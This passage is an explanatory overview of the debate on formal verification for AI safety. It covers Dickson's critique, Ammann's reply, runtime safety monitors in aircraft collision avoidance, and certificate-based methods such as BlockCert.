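Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024, that a proof gives strong guarantees only about symbols. Guarantees about the world also require a model that matches the world and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. For the threats that worry people most, such as an AI helping to create a dangerous pathogen, he thinks the biology is far too complex to model with the necessary rigour. Writing proofs faster would not answer this objection, because even a perfect check of a proof doesn't show whether its premises are true. Dickson accepts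 that formal verification is useful for narrower problems, such as showing that software meets its specification.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, replied to Dickson and other critics in January 2025. She stressed that the guarantees were always meant to be relative to a world model, and that a useful model need not simulate everything. It can be deliberately cautious, as an over-approximation is.

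Supporters also point out that the proof need not be about the large network. A smaller program could check each action the AI proposes and block those it cannot show to be safe. Cofer describes a flight demonstration with a similar design, in which a monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft and switches from a neural network's plan to a backup plan if necessary. One scenario used a deliberately defective network. The design avoids the need to verify the network, but the monitor's predictions still depend on a model of how aircraft move.

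Small controllers give each side some support. Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs show that a guarantee about a whole system is possible when its motion is simple and it has few inputs. But the proofs hold only under narrow assumptions, which is the weakness Dickson describes. A system that reads text or images has too many inputs to cover with cells, and nobody has a specification for one as clear as the 500 ft one.

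Some research on larger networks uses the word "certificate" in a weaker sense. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces parts of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with simpler substitutes. Each comes with a certificate that records how closely it matches the original part on a given set of data. Anyone can recheck the certificate, but it does not cover every possible input.

Ammann's reply leaves open whether a world model can be conservative enough to include the real dangers and still allow the AI to do useful work. Julian and Kochenderfer faced a small version of this problem with HorizontalCAS, where allowing for turn-rate errors produced more alerts.
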